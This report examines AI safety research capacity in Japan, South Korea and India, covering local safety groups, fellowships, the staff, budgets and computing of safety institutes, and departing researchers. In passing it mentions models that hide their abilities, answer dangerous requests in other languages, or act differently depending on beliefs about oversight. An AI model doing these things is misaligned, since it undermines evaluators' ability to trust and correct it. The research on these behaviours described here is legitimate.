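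ALIGN is the only group in the tally with both a home-trained founder and a returnee. Slides from June 2024 list Ryota Kanai as co-founder and Koichi Takahashi, of Keio University and the national research institute RIKEN, as chair (Takahashi, 2024). Takahashi earned a doctorate at Keio, while Kanai earned one at Utrecht in the Netherlands and worked at British universities before starting Araya, a Tokyo AI and neuroscience company.

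Foreign organisations were involved early. In March 2023 Araya and Conjecture, a London company, held the first *Japan AI Alignment Conference* in Tokyo, with money from the Long Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker based outside Japan. The organisers wanted to introduce Japanese researchers to the problem of controlling advanced AI, and Western researchers to Japanese views on it. Two of the five people on Takahashi's list of ALIGN leaders worked at Araya, so the conference probably helped bring the group together.

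But Japan already had people interested in the subject. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an ALIGN director, earned a master's and a doctorate at the University of Tokyo, worked for the electronics company Fujitsu, and in 2015 co-founded a non-profit that studies how to build general AI modelled on the brain (Yamakawa). Another director, Yusuke Hayashi, studied black holes and the early universe and then worked at the Bank of Japan, according to CCBT's *Hayashi Yusuke*. Neither profile lists a job at a Western lab.

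Some of ALIGN's work continues this older Japanese interest. In January 2026 it created a chapter on "intelligence symbiosis", or how humans and AI systems might live together, with Yamakawa as chair. ALIGN says the chapter develops ideas that its members had long advocated (AI Alignment Network, 2026). A group like this could well have formed without Conjecture or the grant, though perhaps later and with less contact with Western safety researchers.

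ALIGN runs webinars and study groups, and has since reached a more academic audience. Aoki, Takatsuki and Minegishi (2025) gave a talk at Japan's national AI conference, in a session that Ryota Takatsuki of ALIGN helped organise. The co-organisers and speakers came from several Japanese universities and research institutes. This matters for the future supply of researchers because students can learn about AI safety at a conference they would attend anyway.

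AI Safety Tokyo seems to owe more to people who moved to Japan. It has run a weekly seminar since January 2023 and aims to get academics, students and professionals working on safety. Its website doesn't identify a founder, but only four of the 29 members and guests listed there have Japanese surnames. Surnames can mislead, but such a low share would be very surprising if most of the group had grown up in Japan.

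Many of them work at technology companies or universities in Tokyo. Three are at Noeon Research, a laboratory developing a new kind of AI system. Others include a software engineer at Google and an associate professor at the University of Tokyo. They probably came to Tokyo for work and then found others who shared an interest in safety.

This kind of gain gets little attention in debates about brain drain, which focus on a country's own emigrants. Japan has perhaps two or three people on Western safety teams, so even a scheme that brought them all home would add very few researchers. Making it easier for foreign engineers to settle in Tokyo might do more for the local safety community.

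### India's independent groups

India's independent groups are younger than CeRAI and depend more on international networks. Axiom Futures came out of Impact Academy, which runs fellowships for people around the world. According to its profile, Axiom Futures ran a two-month fellowship in Bangalore in 2024, where students and professionals worked full-time on a safety project with mentors from Western labs and research institutes. It also offered an online course of eight to ten weeks for newcomers to the field (*Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India*).

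One member of the team, Taufeeque, has worked for a Western safety organisation while still helping at home. After completing a first degree at IIT Bombay in 2022, Taufeeque became a research engineer at FAR AI, a non-profit based in California, while also working as a research manager at Axiom Futures. This isn't a return in the usual sense, and it's unclear from the profile where Taufeeque lives. But it gave people in Bangalore access to someone with current experience of safety research, and they didn't have to persuade that person to leave FAR AI.

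AI Safety India began in 2025 with an introductory programme, *Fundamentals of Safe AI*. The group's founder, Raj, says they took part in SPAR, a mostly online programme that pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers. Raj's profile lists no job at a Western lab and no place of study, so Raj's route counts as unclear.

Raj's route into the field barely existed when Ravindran left for Amherst. A person in India can now take an online course, work remotely with a mentor in California and then start a local group. They will probably have shallower skills than someone who has spent five years on a safety team, but nobody needs to emigrate and return to start a reading group or a first course.

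These groups often get money and coordination from abroad. Prasad coordinates efforts to build the alignment field in India through a grants programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an international charity. In February 2026 BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, presented an online meeting for India's safety and governance groups. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event*, 107 people signed up.

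The meeting ran from 9 p.m. to 11.15 p.m. in India, which was mid-afternoon in London. It may have been held then to suit speakers abroad, or because many attendees had day jobs unrelated to safety. The figure of 107 people includes anyone curious enough to register, and it is still small for the whole of India.

Axiom Futures probably wouldn't exist without foreign support, since an outside organisation created it. AI Safety India might exist without it, because a volunteer can run a reading group at very little cost. CeRAI has salaried professors and would survive if Google withdrew, though it would presumably have to shrink.

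### Where fellows go afterwards

A local fellowship can increase a country's safety research by training people, or reduce it by helping the best ones move abroad. Judging which effect is larger requires knowing where the alumni work. Neither Axiom Futures nor Impact Academy seems to have published this, so the evidence comes from how the programmes work and from a few individual careers.

Impact Academy's international fellowship was almost certain to send some people abroad. *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes placements of three to six months with a safety organisation, in person if the fellow can get a visa. The partners include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, FAR AI, Conjecture and the British government's safety institute. Fellows who do well can expect "reliable opportunities" to stay on full-time. Anyone who recommends a successful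 candidate gets $2,000.

A British government institute can use this fellowship to recruit promising Indian researchers while India is still setting up its own institute, and an ambitious graduate in Hyderabad would find it easy to choose the British one.

The Bangalore fellowship keeps people in India for most of its two months, but it also pays for a week in London. That is long enough to meet future employers, which can help in much the same way as an internship.

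More experienced engineers also take up fellowships overseas. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from the British programme ERA, lists Anna Upreti, a research engineer at the Indian AI company Sarvam, who is studying how a model's beliefs about oversight affect its behaviour. Upreti could return to Sarvam with useful knowledge or join a safety team in London, but one person's career wouldn't show which is more common.

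The best data on alumni comes from Clay, who looked up more than 600 participants and alumni of nine leading safety and governance fellowships, including ERA and MATS, a large research programme centred on Berkeley. None of the nine is an Indian, Korean or Japanese programme, though these matter most here. Clay found that more than 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship, so a survey taken just after a programme ends would include many people between temporary posts. It would be better to wait two or three years.

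Such a survey would also need to ask what people would have done otherwise. Suppose an Indian fellowship trains 20 software engineers. Eight take safety jobs abroad, four find safety work in India and the other eight return to ordinary software jobs. If none of the 20 would have worked on safety without the fellowship, India has gained four safety researchers, even though two-thirds of those working on safety have emigrated. If the eight who left had already been working on safety at Indian universities, India has lost four overall.

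The first possibility seems closer to the truth for now, since the programmes recruit mainly students and professionals who are new to safety. It would become less true as India creates more posts, because fellows would then be leaving jobs where they could have done similar work. The organisers could test this fairly cheaply by comparing where fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place are working three years later.

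South Korea and Japan seem to have fewer programmes that could have this effect. Park Ji-hwan, the head of ThinkforBL, told 김 that South Korea pays to train people in AI, chips and security, but has no AI reliability programme with a proper curriculum, practical exercises and assessment. In Japan, ALIGN and AI Safety Tokyo mostly run seminars and study groups, which people attend alongside a job or a degree. Koreans and Japanese who want full-time training in safety research may have to go abroad.

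## How much research capacity remains at home

South Korea has kept enough engineers to build several of the world's better-known AI models, but only six people at its safety institute test such models. Japan's institute has more staff and far more money. India publishes a great many AI papers, yet its safety institute was still being set up in July 2026. These differences don't closely match how many researchers each country has lost, so emigration probably only partly explains why safety researchers are scarce.

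The table compares the three countries. 김 reports the institute figures, which come from a South Korean lawmaker's office. The programme budgets come from Suri (2025), *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*; Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*; and Chen (2026), *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*. Won are converted at about 1,340 to the dollar, the rate implied by Nam's figures, and a dash marks missing data.

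| Measure | India | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First authors at NeurIPS 2025 | at most 86 | 244 | at most 86 |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | – | 5, later revised to 8 | – |
| Safety institute staff, 2026 | – | 6 technical evaluators | 31 |
| Safety institute budget, 2026 | – | $6.6 million | about $60 million |
| Large state AI programme | $1.3 billion over five years | $3.5 billion, starting in 2027 | up to $6.2 billion over five years |

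### Papers, models and supervisors

India is one of the largest producers of AI research by volume. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 7.6% of the world's AI publications in 2024 to India, slightly more than to the United States (7.3%), though the country was unknown for 39% of publications. But only four of that year's 100 most cited publications had an author in India, compared with 46 for the United States. India has many people who do some AI research but relatively few at the level from which safety teams usually recruit.

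The ten research topics that the AI Index charts don't include safety. India's share of publications is about 19,500 papers, so nearly 200 would be about safety if the proportion were 1%, but only about 20 if it were 0.1%. A simple keyword search wouldn't give a reliable count, because "safety" in the title of an AI paper often refers to self-driving cars or factory robots.

The number of professors who could supervise safety research depends on who counts as qualified. A specialist in computer security could guide a student trying to get round a model's safeguards, and a specialist in language processing could supervise tests in Korean or Tamil, even if neither has worked at a lab like Anthropic. If such professors count, each country has many more potential supervisors than people who currently work on safety, and the amount of research done at home depends on whether professors and students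 choose the subject.

South Korea is expanding its capacity for AI research. It had ten AI graduate schools in early 2025, and its 2026 budget included 61 billion won (about $46 million) to increase the number, according to The Asia Business Daily. MLex's *South Korea sets sharp rise in 2026 R&D funding* (2025) reports that state funding for AI research more than doubled in 2026 to 2.3 trillion won. More AI professors won't necessarily mean more safety professors, but it's easier to persuade an existing professor to change topic than to create a new post.

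South Korea can build large models. Stanford's AI Index originally listed five notable South Korean models for 2025, behind only the United States with 50 and China with 30. LG made four of the five. The science ministry asked Stanford to check again, and the count is due to rise to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*.

The exact number is only a rough guide. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, so a government that asks for a recount may get a higher number than one that doesn't. The AI Index chart also shows only selected countries, so India and Japan may have had some notable models too.

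For safety research, the main benefit of a home-built model is access. A lab in San Francisco may let outsiders send questions to a model but not examine its internals or training data. A company in Seoul might let a student at KAIST examine both. A country that can build these models presumably also has engineers who could learn to test them.

### What the safety institutes can afford

South Korea's safety institute has only a handful of evaluators, and its small budget is enough to explain that without emigration. Britain's institute has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, and a budget of about 121.6 billion won, or roughly 600 million won per person. At that rate, South Korea's 8.9 billion won would pay for about 15 people.

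The comparison with Japan and the United States is less exact, because South Korea's six are the people who run the tests, while the 31 in Japan and 34 in the United States may include other staff. The Asia Business Daily article *AI Safety Research Institute Director* reported in 2024 that the Korean institute planned to have about 30 people in all, so its total staff could be closer to Japan's than the figure of six suggests.

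Japan's institute seems to have secured funding before hiring enough staff. A supplementary budget raised its funding to more than 80 billion won, or about 2.6 billion won per current staff member, over four times the British figure. The institute plans to grow to 60 people this year and eventually to 200. If it fills those posts, the earlier staff shortage was probably due mostly to a lack of money. If many stay empty, Japan has too few people with the right skills or too few who want the job.

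A South Korean government unit that builds public AI services has had trouble hiring. It advertised 26 specialist posts, chose 11 people and expects only seven to start, according to iNews24's *개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복* (2026). The normal pay ceiling for 23 of the posts is below 100 million won. AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned an average of about 107 million won in early 2025, and some at large companies make close to 200 million with bonuses.

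This hiring failure happened in a country that keeps most of its AI researchers. The unit had to compete with Korean companies as well as foreign ones, and developers who stay in Seoul to work for Naver are also unavailable to the government. The safety institute may have a similar problem. Lee Jeong-heon, the lawmaker whose office collected the institute figures, argues that being inside a larger government laboratory makes it harder for the institute to hire, and wants it to control its own budget and appointments.

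South Korea has money for AI, but very little of it goes to safety. President Lee Jae Myung plans to spend 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) on AI, chips and data centres in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'*). The science ministry's part of the plan has 6.15 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to one (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The safety and trust money also has to cover work on deepfakes and ethics assessments.

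The ratio was 36 to one in 2024, and 박's growth rates imply about 141 to one this year. It has worsened because infrastructure spending has grown sharply, while the safety budget itself will rise by 36% in 2027. The ratio is a poor guide to how much safety research a country needs, since buying twice as many chips doesn't double the number of tests worth running. The absolute amount, about $20 million, is a better reason for concern. After criticism in parliament, the ministry said it would announce safety measures in December 2026, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

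Japan's priorities look somewhat more balanced than South Korea's. The Japanese government is spending 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) this fiscal year on a model led by SoftBank, roughly 40 times the budget of its safety institute. South Korea's planned investment in a similar project is more than 500 times its own institute's current budget. The figures cover different years, and South Korea's investment may be spread over several, so only the broad difference is meaningful.

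### Computing power since 2025

In early 2025, university researchers in South Korea had very little modern computing equipment. For national projects, KAIST had about 40 servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Only two of these servers contained the H100, then the standard chip for advanced research, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Even Those Are Secondhand" Only 2 Units at Korea's Top KAIST*. A server usually holds eight, so the two would have held about 16 H100s. At Korea University, researchers joined waiting lists.

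Poor equipment can drive researchers abroad as well as limit the work of those who stay. The head of Maum AI, a Korean company, told the newspaper that good researchers began to join after the company spent a year's revenue on 100 H100 GPUs. This is one executive's account, but it makes sense because experience with large systems helps an AI researcher's career. If South Korea has lost researchers for this reason, appeals to come home would do little without better machines.

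Governments have bought many GPUs since then. South Korea used an extra budget in 2025 to buy about 13,000 advanced GPUs, and plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips in 2027. India had arranged for 10,000 GPUs by early 2025, according to Suri, and had more than 38,000 available at subsidised prices by the end of that year. Japan's national research body for industrial science runs a public supercomputer with about 6,000 H200s, a successor to the H100.

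These totals are a poor guide to what a safety researcher can use. The new South Korean chips are for a project that aims to compete with leading Chinese models and requires companies to match the government's investment. A doctoral student who wants to test whether a model hides its abilities may still have to wait for a university server.

The safety institute has five GPU servers, two rented from a commercial cloud provider. Lee's office says this isn't enough to test the largest models properly. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so running the model would take at least two. If the institute's servers are of this type, it could run two copies at once.

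That would be enough to ask a model questions, but slow for the thousands of automated attacks that a thorough test may involve. Fully retraining the model to see what it can do without its safeguards takes several times as much memory. The institute can test a company's private model on the company's machines, so the shortage mainly affects work on models that anyone can download. Britain's institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

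South Korea plans to buy 10,000 Vera Rubin chips and expects to pay about 390 million won for each, presumably including servers and other equipment. Reserving 1% of them for safety research would provide 100 chips worth 39 billion won, more than the ministry's whole safety and trust budget for 2027.

### The professors who left

The best-known evidence of a serious loss comes from The Korea Herald's editorial *Korea's academic exodus* (2025), which reports that 56 professors left Seoul National University over four years for academic posts abroad, mostly in the United States. The editorial doesn't give their fields. Because they went to other universities, the figure can't be used as a count of recruits to Western labs.

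An official count is much lower. The Asia Business Daily's *A Country That Undervalues Talent* cites education ministry data showing that only 17 full-time faculty left Seoul National for foreign universities or companies over about five years. This count includes full, associate and assistant professors, and the 56 may include other staff. Even so, the gap is so large that the two numbers should be quoted together.

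The same data allow a rough estimate of how many of the 56 worked in AI. Seoul National, Chung-Ang and Hanyang universities lost 99 professors between 2021 and August 2025, 36 of them in engineering or the natural sciences. If the 56 had the same mix, about 20 were scientists or engineers. If between a tenth and a quarter of those worked on AI, Seoul National lost between two and five AI professors. The same calculation starting from 17 instead of 56 gives one or two.

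Departures from the three universities rose from 11 in 2021 to 31 in 2024. There were 15 in the first eight months of 2025, so the total for that year may well have been lower. Some of the 99 who left probably stayed in South Korea. Lim Kyungho, a university president quoted in the article, says that regional universities lose staff to the capital, while industry and foreign employers recruit from universities in the capital.

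Many professors who leave South Korea's specialised science institutes move to other universities in the country. The Korea Herald reports that KAIST and three similar institutes lost 119 professors over the same four years in which Seoul National lost 56. In an earlier count of 160 departures, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *'Students to Medical Schools, Professors to Capital Area'*, 32 professors went to Seoul National, 16 to the science university POSTECH, 13 to KAIST and 51 to universities in the Seoul area. The 51 may include the 32 at Seoul National, so the share who took jobs at other South Korean universities is between 50% and 70%.

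A professor's move from Daejeon to Seoul isn't brain drain, though it can hurt the students left behind. If the professor can take on as many students in Seoul, South Korea may lose nothing overall.

Several of the most prominent recent departures were to China. Financial News (2026) names five senior scientists who left for Chinese institutions, including Song Ik-ho, an honorary professor at KAIST. At least three of the five were already honorary or former professors in South Korea. The South Korean government has announced a scheme that would let outstanding professors work past the usual retirement age of 65. This could keep people like Song, but it would not help retain young researchers with offers from companies like OpenAI.

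The 56 departures are weak evidence of harm to safety research. Most of these professors probably worked on something other than AI, and it would be surprising if more than one worked on safety. Serious harm is still possible, because the professors who leave are probably better than average, and a field with very few supervisors can suffer badly from losing one.

### How much of the shortage departures explain

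Researchers often assume that emigration weakens AI research at home. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that losing talented people to the big technology centres makes poorer countries less able to develop AI. They cite figures on where AI researchers work, which show that many people move but not what their home countries would have achieved if those people had stayed. The chapter also describes universities without enough computing power or specialised staff, and these shortages could be causing the departures.

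Britain and South Korea had similar numbers of first authors at NeurIPS 2025, but Britain's safety institute has more than 100 technical staff, while South Korea's has six evaluators. Britain does have advantages, including Google DeepMind and an older safety community in London, and it can recruit abroad more easily. Still, a shortage of AI researchers can't explain most of such a large difference in staffing, and Britain chose to spend about 14 times as much on its institute.

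Japan is another case where emigration explains little. It has almost no net outflow of AI researchers, and probably only two or three of its people work on Western safety teams. Even if they all returned, they would add less than a tenth to the staff of the national institute. Japan lost some researchers in earlier decades, which may have done some damage, but keeping people at home hasn't been enough to create a large safety field.

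Japan might even benefit from having more people abroad. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute argues that the country's long-standing preference for workers trained at home has made it less competitive. In a new field like AI safety, a few Japanese researchers with experience in London or San Francisco could bring back methods that are hard to learn from papers.

It is harder to judge whether emigration is the main problem in South Korea. About 25 Koreans may work on Western safety teams, four times the number of evaluators at the institute. But the country has 77 NeurIPS authors at home for every 23 abroad. If safety researchers were divided in the same way, about 84 would be in South Korea.

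Suppose a careful count found only 20 safety researchers in South Korea. The retention rate for safety researchers would then be 44%, far below the rate for AI researchers in general. Koreans who work on safety may be unusually likely to leave, in which case the country would be losing safety researchers. Or Koreans may leave for ordinary reasons, such as a doctorate, and take up safety only once they're abroad. In that case, if the 25 now abroad had stayed, they might have worked on chatbots or computer vision instead.

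The second explanation seems more likely, because South Korea has had few jobs in AI safety and little specialised training. Asking the 25 when they first worked on the subject would be an easy way to find out.

If they came home, they would also need somewhere to work. Paying 25 people the lowest Silicon Valley salary quoted earlier, 300 million won, would cost 7.5 billion won a year. That is 84% of the institute's current budget, more than it can afford, but the government could afford it, since it is only 0.16% of the 4.7 trillion won planned for the new model project.

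Departures probably matter most in India. If a fifth of its safety researchers work at home, as a fifth of its conference authors did in 2022, then about 80 abroad would mean only 20 in India. Getting even a quarter of the emigrants back would double the number at home. They would also bring experience of working on leading models, which far fewer people in India have.

Money need not be the obstacle in India. Paying 80 people 6 million rupees a year each, the highest salary under the country's new return scheme, would cost 480 million rupees a year. The national AI mission has about 104 billion rupees over five years, so this would be a little over 2% of its average annual budget. Suri argues that the mission concentrated on computing power and language models and neglected talent, data and research. He recommends four to six well-funded research centres with internationally competitive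 pay.

Three countries are too few to measure how much each factor matters. The people who leave may also be the ones who would have started a safety group, and a comparison of totals would miss that. Still, the comparison suggests that South Korea and Japan are unlikely to solve the problem just by persuading people to stay.

### Western labs' offices in Asia

Researchers no longer have to emigrate to work for some Western labs, but the labs' new Asian offices offer few research jobs because they mainly serve customers, support local developers and deal with governments. OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo in April 2024 and another in Seoul in 2025, and it also announced one for Delhi in 2025. Anthropic opened an office in Tokyo in October 2025 and announced offices in Bengaluru and Seoul the same month.

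Microsoft has had a research lab in Bengaluru since 2005, and Google has had one there since 2019. Both have worked on AI in Indian languages. Some of this work is relevant to safety, since a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hindi. That is different from having a safety team, however, and it is unclear whether the newer OpenAI and Anthropic offices employ any safety researchers.

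An AI company's local office can help a safety institute get access to the company's models even if the office has no researchers. When Anthropic opened its Tokyo office, it signed an agreement to work with Japan's safety institute on evaluating AI. A nearby contact may be more useful than another researcher to a government that needs a company's permission to test unreleased models.

The research labs keep some people in the country who would otherwise leave. Suri makes this argument about Facebook's Paris lab and thinks similar centres could help India. The labs' staff may also help knowledge flow back because they work for the same companies as emigrants in California, as the Indian patent evidence suggested.

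But the labs also compete with universities for staff. If a professor in Bengaluru takes a job at a company across town, the move doesn't appear in migration statistics, but the university may lose a supervisor. Joint appointments can help by letting the professor keep teaching and supervising. Students can also benefit if the company lets them use its computers and publish what they find.

Some jobs at these labs are also a step towards emigration. Microsoft's Bengaluru lab takes recent graduates for up to two years, and many then go abroad for a doctorate. The work gives them research experience in India that they might not get at university, but it also makes them stronger candidates for American programmes.

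David Ha and Llion Jones, who had both worked for Google in Tokyo, co-founded the research company Sakana AI there in 2023. Both are foreigners, and Japan gained the lab because they had come to work in Tokyo and chose to stay.
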